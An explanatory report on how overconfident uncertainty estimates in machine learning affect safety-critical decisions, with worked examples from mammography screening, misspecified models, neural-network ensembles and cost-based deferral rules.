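# Overconfident Uncertainty Estimates in Safety-Critical Machine Learning: What They Do to Decisions

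## Uncertainty estimates and the decisions that use them

An uncertainty estimate is a figure that a machine-learning system gives with a prediction to show how wrong the prediction may be. In medicine, transport and other high-stakes work, this figure often determines whether the system acts on its own, gives no answer, or hands the case to a person. An overconfident estimate understates the possible error, so the system acts in cases it should have left to a person.

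In the Dutch national breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a different arrangement, which Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested on 41,469 past exams from Utrecht. For each exam, an AI model produced a score for the probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that score was. When the uncertainty was above a set limit, the exam went to two radiologists as usual. When it was below, the AI decided alone, recalling the woman for further tests if the cancer score was high enough and otherwise passing the exam as normal.

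The researchers chose both limits on half of the data and checked the result on the other half. The AI decided 38% of the exams alone. The arrangement would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. It worked because the uncertainty estimate picked out the exams that the model handled well. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random exam with cancer gets a higher score than a random exam without, was 0.96 for the "certain" exams and 0.87 for the rest.

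This was a retrospective study, so no patient's care depended on it. Later, in September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for an AI product that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, all remaining exams still go to at least one radiologist, and the company's headline study tested a different mode. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately.

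### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because the predictor lacks knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas no further information would settle the coin toss.

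The coin is a case of **aleatoric uncertainty**, which is randomness in the outcome that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. **Epistemic uncertainty** is uncertainty about the true probabilities themselves, which more data or a better model could reduce. A mammogram can involve either. If a certain kind of shadow turns out to be cancer half the time, training on more mammograms will not change that. But if an exam comes from an unfamiliar scanner, the model may have had too few examples to learn from. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what the system can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a second measurement can separate two classes that overlap on the first. Similarly, an ultrasound might resolve a shadow that, based on the mammogram alone, is equally likely to be cancer or not.

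The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters to a decision when the system can refuse to answer, wait or ask for help. A radiologist may do no better than the model on an ambiguous shadow, but one who knows a scanner that is unfamiliar to the model may do much better on its images. If the system has to answer, the distinction may not matter, because a 50% chance is the same whatever its source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way.

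Engineers mostly estimate epistemic uncertainty by producing several predictions for the same case and measuring how much they differ. An **ensemble** is a set of models trained separately, for example the same neural network started from different random weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced using ensembles of neural networks this way. A **Bayesian model** has a probability distribution over weights, given the data, instead of a single best set. The engineer draws several sets of weights from this distribution and makes a prediction with each. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, treat the two methods as versions of one idea because both yield a distribution over possible predictions.

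The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty in two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it to Bayesian neural networks:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic estimate. For example, an ensemble of three models measures the diameter of a lesion. The models' mean predictions are 9, 12 and 15 millimetres, and their variances are 3, 4 and 5. The average variance is 4. The means lie 3, 0 and 3 millimetres from their average of 12, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The total variance is 10, and more than half of it comes from disagreement between the models.

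The same sum works for yes-or-no outcomes, where a probability p has variance p(1 − p). If three members all put the chance of cancer at 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If they put it at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but about 0.11 of it is epistemic. A system that uses only the average prediction cannot distinguish these two cases. The measure that did best in the Dutch study, the entropy of the mean cancer score, has this limitation because it rises as the mean approaches 0.5, whether or not the members agree.

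The second term measures disagreement between the members' predictions, which is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) uses the term "construct drift" for computing an uncertainty for one thing and citing it for another, and gives the spread of model outputs as one example. In the lesion example, if all three members had predicted 12 millimetres, the epistemic estimate would have been zero, even if the lesion measured 20.

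Ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer when they share a wrong assumption. A model is **misspecified** when its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe a car approaching a point where its lane splits in two. Some drivers go left and some go right. A model that assumes steering directions follow a single bell curve predicts the average of the two, so the car drives between the lanes. More data would not help, because a bell curve has only one peak. An ensemble of such models would not reveal the error, because every member makes the same assumption. Researchers disagree about whether to count misspecification as epistemic uncertainty. It counts under the definition above, because a better model would remove it, but the usual epistemic estimates leave it out.

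### Calibration is separate from ranking

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. **Overconfidence** means understating the chance of error or the range of possible values.

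The usual summary is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average stated probability in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the number overall. Consider an invented model that sorts 300 patients into three groups.

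| Patients | Stated probability of cancer | Patients who have cancer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.10 |

The model ranks patients well, with an AUC of 0.87 and the groups in the right order, but it is overconfident in every row of the table, with an ECE of 0.08. Suppose a clinic orders further tests for anyone whose chance of cancer is 3% or more. It sends the first hundred patients home because the model puts their risk at 1%, when their real risk is 5%. It tests everyone else, as it should. The smallest gap between stated and real risk changes a hundred decisions and the two largest change none, so an average such as the ECE is a poor guide to how miscalibration will affect decisions.

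Sensible engineering choices can produce a model that ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out mammograms that need no human review. Cancer is rare in screening (149 of 5,997 cases in one of their datasets), so they balanced the training batches between cases with and without cancer. This made cancer appear more common during training than it is in screening, so they treat the network's outputs as scores for ranking cases rather than as probabilities.

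Two repairs are widely used. The first, **temperature scaling**, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on fresh labelled data. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes or the accuracy, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains. In the table above, a temperature of about 1.6 would turn 0.01, 0.10 and 0.90 into roughly 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80, and the clinic would test the right people.

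**Conformal prediction** uses the size of a model's errors on held-out cases to put a margin around each new prediction, wide enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) derives this guarantee from the assumption that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the guarantee holds on average across the population. The margins can therefore fail more often for a particular group of patients.

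Both repairs need labelled cases that resemble future cases. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to, and it can undo either repair. Vara names new mammography hardware, new sites and changes in the screening age range as sources of drift. Its product includes a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading when signals such as the recall rate go outside set limits.

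### Thresholds, abstention and deferral

An uncertainty estimate can affect a decision in three ways. A **risk threshold**, such as the clinic's 3%, is the estimated probability above which a person or system acts, for example by treating, alerting or braking. **Abstention** means that the system declines to answer. **Deferral** means that it passes the case to a person or another model. Guo and colleagues argued for deferral in 2017, when they wrote that a diagnostic network with low confidence should hand control to doctors. The Dutch scan reader applies a threshold to the cancer score and defers cases when its uncertainty is high.

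When a system can abstain or defer, its **coverage** is the share of cases it decides itself (38% in the Dutch study), and its **selective risk** is its error rate on those cases. A more cautious system has lower coverage and, if its uncertainty estimates are informative, lower selective risk. "Coverage" also often means the share of intervals that contain the truth, but "interval coverage" is a clearer term for that.

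Selective risk is hard to measure when errors are rare. On the dataset with 149 cancers, Shafie and colleagues' method dismissed 19.74% of cases, or about 1,180, with a target of catching 98% of cancers. That target allows two missed cancers, which would be a selective risk of roughly 0.17%. Because an estimate based on so few errors is imprecise, they judge the method by a 99% upper confidence bound on the cancer rate among dismissed cases. With two misses, that bound would be about 0.7%, four times the observed rate.

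### When the uncertainty estimate is to blame

A bad outcome after a confident prediction may have a cause other than overconfidence, such as a poor prediction, a badly chosen threshold or inattention by the person in charge. Overconfidence caused the outcome if the same prediction with a correct uncertainty estimate would have led to a different and better decision. For a risk score, where one number serves as both prediction and uncertainty estimate, "the same prediction" means the same ranking of patients. The case of the clinic's first hundred patients meets this criterion, because the model's ranking was fine and a correct risk estimate of 5% would have led the clinic to send them for tests.

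In the Dutch data, two women aged 67 and 63 had invasive cancer, but the AI's cancer scores, 40 and 44 out of 100, were too low for it to recall either of them. The uncertainty values were high, at 0.86 and 0.98, so the hybrid arrangement would have made up for the poor predictions by sending both exams to radiologists, who had recalled both women.

The third woman, aged 52, had an early, non-invasive cancer. The AI gave her exam a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so the hybrid arrangement would have missed the cancer. This case alone cannot show whether the AI was overconfident. The low uncertainty was correct if nearly all exams with similar outputs are free of cancer, since any such system will miss a few exceptions. If many of those exams contain cancer, the estimate was too low, and a correct one would have sent her exam to radiologists.

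Even then, whether handing over a case leads to a better result, as the test requires, depends on who receives it. The first radiologist to read this woman's mammogram scored it as normal, the second found it suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration. In a programme with a single reader, a correct uncertainty estimate might not have led to her recall.

The size of the harm also depends on what the system is compared with. If the comparison is with a perfect model, every missed cancer counts. If it is with a default action, only cases in which the system did worse than that fallback would have done count. If it is with having no system at all, harm means that patients or road users end up worse off overall. By that measure, the Dutch arrangement detected about one fewer cancer per 10,000 exams, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In screening, the last two comparisons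 are nearly the same because the fallback is the double reading that would take place without the AI, but in a car they can differ widely because the fallback may be to brake to a halt, while without the system a human would be driving.

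## Theory: why a wrong model becomes too sure

More data can make a misspecified model's estimates more precise without making its predictions correct. This happens with a model as simple as a straight line fitted to a curve, and with much larger models too.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose an engineer measures y, which equals x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The values of x are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The engineer assumes that y follows a straight line with the same noise everywhere, and fits the line by least squares. Because x² is symmetric around zero, the best line has a slope of 0 and a height equal to the average of x², which is 1/3. The fitted line approaches this constant as data accumulate.

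At x = 0 the true average of y is 0, so the prediction is off by 0.33. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty here is the standard error of the line, which shows how much the line would move if the engineer repeated the measurements. At x = 0 it is about 0.031 with 100 measurements and 0.003 with 10,000. The prediction error stays the same as the standard error shrinks, so it rises from about 11 standard errors to about 106.

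The engineer estimates the noise from the scatter of the measurements around the line. That scatter includes the curve's own departures from the line:

estimated noise variance = variance of x² + true noise variance = 0.089 + 0.010 = 0.099

This gives a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.10. Nine tenths of the apparent noise variance is misfit that a parabola would remove, but the calculation includes it in the aleatoric uncertainty.

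The table gives the result at three values of x. The last column combines the estimated noise with the standard error of the line.

| x | True average | Prediction | Error | Standard error, 100 points | Standard error, 10,000 points | Predictive standard deviation, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
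| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 0.113 | 0.011 | 0.33 |

Within the range of the data, the total uncertainty is about right on average. With plenty of data, the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.28 to 0.95 and contains about 96% of new measurements, because the inflated noise estimate covers the error that the standard error misses. At x = 1, however, the interval contains only about 31% of new measurements. Near x = 0.58, where the line crosses the curve, the prediction is right and the interval is three times wider than necessary. The total uncertainty is almost the same for every x, so it would be of little use to a system that defers uncertain cases.

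Outside the range of the data, even the total predictive standard deviation is much too small. At x = 2, the error is about 11 times as large. The standard error grows with distance from the data, from 0.031 to 0.113, but it allows only for a slightly different slope, not for a bend in the line. More data make the problem worse. With 10,000 points, the error at x = 2 is closer to 12 predictive standard deviations.

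### The general result

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior distribution over a model's parameters and updates it with data to get a posterior distribution. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, the posterior approaches a bell curve whose width matches the real sampling error of the estimate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, then contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments.

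*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves a version of the theorem for wrong models. The posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but around the least wrong parameter, θ*, because none is true. θ* minimises the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average log-probability a forecaster loses by using the model instead of the true distribution. For the straight line, θ* is a height of 1/3, a slope of 0 and a noise level of 0.31.

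The width of the posterior is a separate problem. With n observations:

posterior variance ≈ V⁻¹ / n

real variance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n

Here V measures how sharply the divergence rises as the parameters move away from θ*, and J measures how much the gradient of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. The two formulas agree when the model is correct, because V then equals J, but they generally differ when the model is wrong. Statisticians call the second formula the "sandwich" because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

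A wrong model's posterior can be too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, the model's 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that the posterior can also be too narrow or too wide in models whose parameters vary between groups.

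For the straight line, the usual standard error is right for the height at x = 0 but about a fifth too small for the slope, because the misfit is largest at the ends of the range, where measurements influence the slope most. So a 95% interval for the slope contains the best slope only about 89% of the time. The sandwich formula would correct the slope's standard error, but it would leave the line at 1/3 and the error at x = 0 unchanged. It gives the right uncertainty about θ*, which is useful only if θ* is what the analyst wants to know. Bochkina (2022) notes in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that analysts usually assume it is.

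*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that the theorem also requires a single least wrong parameter, which neural networks do not have because many different weight settings produce the same predictions. For networks, the theorem therefore suggests what to look for, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Choosing between wrong models

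An analyst with several candidate models can compute a posterior probability for each. Yang and Zhu studied this method in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) because biologists who use it to reconstruct evolutionary trees often get probabilities close to 100%, sometimes for trees that contradict each other.

They illustrate the problem with a fair coin. One model says that the chance of heads is 0.4, the other that it is 0.6, and the analyst gives each a prior probability of one half. The two models are equally wrong, so the data favour neither in the long run. After n tosses with x heads, the odds for the first model against the second are:

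(0.4 / 0.6)^(2x − n)

With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, the exponent is 12 and the odds are about 1 to 130. Six heads more than an even split are enough to give the model with a bias towards heads a probability of 99.2%. Chance determines which model is favoured, but one of the two gets more than 99% in about 73% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, and in about 99% of datasets with a million.

Yang and Zhu proved that this happens whenever two models are equally wrong and still make different predictions at their best settings. If the predictions become identical in the limit, the probability varies from dataset to dataset without going to an extreme.

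Two real models are rarely wrong by exactly the same amount, so the case of unequal errors matters more in practice. Suppose the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth and will win given enough data, but with 1,000 tosses the worse model gets more than 99% of the support in 14.8% of datasets. It gets that much support in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. Yang and Zhu write that over that range the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The effect depends on the models being wrong in opposite directions. When both are too low, as with 0.4 and 0.42, the better one wins without trouble.

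Oelrich, Ding and colleagues documented the same behaviour in prominent applications in economics and neuroscience (*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, 2024). They found it likely when the candidate models approximate the truth in very different ways, are very flexible, or underestimate the variability of the data. A system that weights its candidates by these probabilities then relies almost entirely on one of them, so any disagreement among them barely affects the uncertainty estimate.

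In Yang and Zhu's second example, enough data lead to the less wrong model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a regression problem in which more data seem to lead away from the least wrong model. About half of their data points had x between −1 and 1 and y values that were pure noise around zero. The other half lay exactly at (0, 0). The best prediction is zero everywhere, which the simplest candidate model, a constant, can express. The other candidates were polynomials of increasing degree, up to 50 in one version. The models' only false assumption was that the noise is the same at every x.

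As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models, which predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at exactly zero, the problem disappeared.

Their explanation is that a mixture of bad models can be closer to the truth than the best single model. The complex curves agree near x = 0 and differ elsewhere, so their average prediction has a small variance at x = 0 and a larger one away from it. The real noise has the same pattern, which no single candidate can reproduce. Because the mixture assigns good probabilities at x = 0, Bayesian updating gives weight to the curves that make it up, although each of them predicts poorly on its own.

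Grünwald and van Ommen say their experiments suggest inconsistency but do not prove it, because they could only use finite samples and finite sets of models. In a variant with one large model instead of many candidates, the posterior recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. The effect was also smaller when the easy points had a little noise and lay somewhere else. Still, the example shows that the posterior can miss the right curve, even when the model contains it, because of a wrong assumption about noise.

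### Two statistical repairs

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Statisticians call a likelihood raised to the power η a tempered likelihood. With η = 1 this gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes chooses η by predicting each data point from the earlier ones and picking the value with the lowest total loss. It scores the predictions of individual parameter draws from the posterior, because the averaged prediction can look good even when the individual models are bad. In the polynomial example it chose an η of about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. However, the posterior takes longer to settle, since at η = 0.4 a hundred data points count roughly as forty.

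Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose a different fix, called bagging. The analyst draws many new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, computes the model probabilities for each, and averages them. For the coin that came up heads 506 times in 1,000, many of the resampled datasets would contain more tails than heads, so bagging would lower the probability of the heads-biased model from 99.2% to about 65%. The bagged probability would still vary widely from one original dataset to another, but one of the two models would get more than 99% in only about 2% of them, compared with 73% without bagging.

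Neither repair helps much with the straight line. With 100 points, an η of 0.4 would raise the standard error at x = 0 from 0.031 to 0.050, and bagging would raise it to 0.044, but the error there is 0.33. Both methods reduce overconfidence about which of the available models is best, but if those models are all straight lines, none can fit the curve.

### Neural networks: the error that members share

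Jiménez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks. For squared error, the expected error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction that the training method would give over many datasets and random starts. Variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Disagreement between ensemble members can show variance but not bias.

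Many networks also estimate the noise at each input. Jiménez and colleagues use a known result to show that this estimate absorbs the bias:

expected noise estimate at x = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

For the straight line at x = 0, that would be 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.12, so the model would count its own error as random noise. A system that refers a case for help only when epistemic uncertainty is high would then decide this case itself.

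The paper tested this on data from a function that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the oscillations. On the left, where its predictions were wrong, it gave a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one, when the first should have been low and the second high.

They also checked whether common methods estimate the variance correctly. Because they knew the process that generated the data, they could draw 20 fresh datasets and train ten networks on each. They used the variance across these 200 networks as a reference. The table shows the average epistemic variance for the reference and for seven methods.

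| Method | 100 data points | 500 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble (each member has its own resampled data) | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (one network, with random units off at each pass) | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference (a simple distribution over the weights) | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
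| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (sampling from the posterior by simulation) | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one set of weights) | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 points, the ensembles and dropout gave between a seventh and a quarter of the reference variance. One reason is that all members of a standard ensemble learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects the random start of training but not the chance involved in which data were collected. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation gave about 50 and 100 times the reference variance. Jiménez and colleagues write that every method fell below the reference, which is inconsistent with their own figures. They do acknowledge that Bayesian methods gave higher estimates when data were scarce, and attribute this to a failure to learn the function.

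In a second test, the task was to predict the logarithm of trip duration from records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The researchers split the records into 100 parts and trained five networks on each, which gave a reference variance of 0.0129. The ensemble's average estimate was 0.0083, about a third too low. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 0.115, about nine times the reference. The Laplace approximation, the furthest off in the first test, came within about 6%. The researchers had set its assumed noise to 2 in the first test and 0.1 in the second, so the size of its error may depend on such settings as much as on the method.

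Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This advice suits ensembles and dropout, but not a method whose estimate can be fifty times too large. A system that used such a method might defer nearly everything.

Evidential regression is a form of evidential deep learning, in which a single network learns to output both a prediction and a distribution that represents its epistemic uncertainty. Using one network saves computation, but the training data contain outcomes, not probabilities. If half the patients in a group have cancer, the outcomes are the same whether the network assigns each patient a risk of exactly 0.5 or a range of possible risks from 0.1 to 0.9. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not push a network towards representing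 this kind of uncertainty faithfully. According to Jiménez and colleagues, later analyses found that the size of the estimate depends heavily on a penalty term that the engineer chooses, so it is meaningful only for comparing one case with another. In their test, the evidential estimate rose from 0.003 to 0.013 as data increased, while the reference fell, so the agreement between the two at 500 points looks like a coincidence.

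### Whether larger networks solve the problem

One objection is that a large neural network can approximate almost any function, so using one instead of a straight line should remove the misfit. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles of classifiers, accepts that ensembles count misfit as noise when the model class is too restricted, but argues that the problem disappears with sufficiently expressive models.

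This is right about one source of bias, approximation error. Jiménez and colleagues agree that if a network is flexible enough, some setting of its weights fits the truth. But training may not find that setting, because data are finite and engineers deliberately restrain networks, for instance by stopping training early, so that they do not memorise noise. The networks in the synthetic test had this kind of bias. More data reduced the ensemble's average bias, from 0.147 with 100 points to 0.100 with 500. But its epistemic estimate also fell, from a standard deviation of about 0.08 to about 0.06, and remained smaller than the bias.

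Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the reply on language models, which predict the next word or word fragment in a text. They measured how far a model's average loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, and split this excess into two parts. The visible part is the loss that an ensemble removes by combining its members' predictions, which it can do only when they disagree. The invisible part is the excess that remains, including errors that the members share.

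Both parts shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the error in larger models, which supports the reply. This support is limited because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for natural text, and under some estimates the share grows only slowly. The result is also an average over ordinary text, so it does not show that disagreement is high in the cases where a model is badly wrong.

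The gain also depends on training the members separately from the start, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would show. LoRA, which adapts a finished model by training a small number of extra weights, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the weights from the same point. A hospital that fine-tunes five copies of one commercial model would get an ensemble whose members share most of their errors.

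A more flexible model does not help where there are no data. A large network would fit the parabola well between −1 and 1, but the measurements would not show what happens at x = 2. In an extreme example from Young, all the training data come from one setting and the question concerns another. A hidden yes-or-no fact determines the answer in the second setting but has no effect on the data from the first. However much data the engineer collects in the first setting, any answer has only an even chance of being right, while one observation from the second setting would settle the question. If the training data include a few cases from the second setting, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to their share.

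An ensemble may not reveal this ignorance. Young proves that under one kind of training, in which the networks learn from many simulated datasets, the members' disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In an experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude. When networks instead fit a single dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and its scale depends on the training settings the engineer chose, so it can be far too large or far too small. Both results hold for idealised forms of training, and ordinary ensembles fall somewhere between them. Tests on recorded data can show how much disagreement rises in practice when conditions change.

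*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies differently. It proves a version of the claim that disagreement cannot detect bias, but argues that a model's epistemic estimates can still be trustworthy locally if they are calibrated. The difference lies in the definition of bias. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for that particular input, while *Can we trust our models?* compares it with the average over all cases that receive the same prediction. By the second standard, the flat line at 1/3 has no bias, since it gives every x the same prediction and the average of y is 1/3. That standard is good enough for someone who decides about the whole group at once, but not for someone who has to decide about the case at x = 0.

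### Predicting the error directly

If disagreement misses bias, an engineer could measure the errors instead. Lahlou and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name **Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction** (DEUP). A second model learns to predict the loss of the first from its errors on data that it did not see in training. The epistemic estimate is the excess error:

epistemic uncertainty = expected loss of the prediction − loss of the best possible predictor

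For the straight line, this method works where the standard error failed. Near x = 0, the squared errors on fresh measurements would average 0.121. Subtracting the true noise variance of 0.010 leaves 0.111, and the square root of that is the actual error, 0.33. Jiménez and colleagues agree that such methods are robust to bias, but say the drawback is having to train and maintain a second model.

The subtraction is a more serious difficulty because it requires the true noise. The engineer can find this by measuring y repeatedly at the same x, but a hospital cannot observe the same patient's outcome many times. Without the subtraction, the method gives the total expected error. This is still more useful than the line's own estimate because it varies with x. It would be 0.35 at x = 0, 0.10 where the line crosses the curve and 0.67 at x = 1, while the line's estimate is close to 0.31 at all three.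 However, a hospital deciding whether to defer to a doctor cannot learn from the total whether the doctor would do better than the model.

The second model can also be wrong in the same way as the first. If the engineer predicts the squared error with another straight line in x, the errors on the left and right balance, and the result is a constant 0.099, the same as the original noise estimate. Neither model has data at x = 2, so a flexible error predictor trained between −1 and 1 could give almost any value there, including a low one. DEUP therefore needs held-out cases from the conditions in which the system will work.

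## Theory: what a wrong confidence costs a decision

A wrong uncertainty estimate does harm only if it changes what the system does, so even a badly wrong estimate may do no harm. When it does change the system's action, the size of the harm depends on how far the true risk is from the decision threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a system can either decide a case itself or pass it to a reviewer who is always right. If it decides, the expected cost is the chance of an error times the cost of an error. If it defers, the cost is that of the review. It should therefore defer when:

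chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

Chow published this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for the case where all errors cost the same. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the version for arbitrary costs. The total cost is a sum over cases, and the choice in one case does not affect the others, so taking the lower-cost option in each case gives the lowest total.

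When missed dangers and false alarms have different costs, a system needs a separate deferral threshold for each prediction. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a study of river temperatures, uses illustrative costs of 100 for a missed danger, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the system predicts "safe", the only possible error is a miss, so it should defer when the chance of error is above 1/100, or 1%. If it predicts "danger", the only possible error is a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3, or 33%.

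The table applies the 1% threshold to four cases that the system classifies as safe. The **excess decision cost** is the expected cost of the decision taken minus that of the best decision under the true probabilities.

| Stated risk | True risk | Decision | Its expected cost | Cost of the best decision | Excess decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | System decides | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | System decides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
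| 2% | 0.5% | Review | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 30% | Review | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last estimate is the furthest from the truth, but it costs nothing because the case goes to review either way. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the general formula. With these costs it is:

excess decision cost = 100 × |true risk − 1%| if the stated and true risks are on opposite sides of 1%, and 0 otherwise

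Overconfidence can cost far more here than underconfidence. Skipping a needed review adds up to 99 to the expected cost, when an error is certain, while an unnecessary review adds at most 1, when the true risk is zero. Overconfidence has the worse worst case whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review. The total also depends on how often each mistake happens. Skipping the review of one case with a true risk of 5% costs as much as eight unnecessary reviews of cases with a risk of 0.5%, and in screening, such low-risk cases are far more common.

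### What calibration error reveals about cost

A wrong risk estimate changes a decision only when the decision threshold lies between the stated risk and the true risk. The excess loss from that decision is therefore at most the gap between the two risks times the loss from an error. *ConfTriage* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a system in which a language model assesses lung nodules and defers some to specialists. Its bound has a second term for cases where the system and an ideal policy disagree about whether to defer.

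Such a bound is weak when errors cause large losses. If a miss has a loss of 100 and a review has a loss of 1, an average gap of one percentage point allows an excess loss of up to 1 per case, which equals the loss from reviewing every case.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared their formula with ordinary calibration measures on 14 hate-speech datasets, using six pretrained models and 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. They used the formula to predict how much each model's decisions would gain from recalibration, then recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated to observed probabilities. The predictions explained most of the variation in the gains (r² = 0.88). The ECE and three similar measures were almost unrelated to the gains.

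Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that an engineer can move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities, as long as the true risk rises with the stated risk. The invented clinic from the first section, which wrongly sent home a hundred patients with a stated risk of 1%, could have lowered its threshold from 3% to 1%. Choosing that threshold would have required the same labelled data as recalibrating the model.

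### Imperfect reviewers and limited reviews

A reviewer who makes mistakes raises the cost of deferring. If the reviewer is right with probability a, and p is the true chance of danger, Yu and colleagues give the cost as:

cost of deferring = cost of a review + (1 − a) × [p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm]

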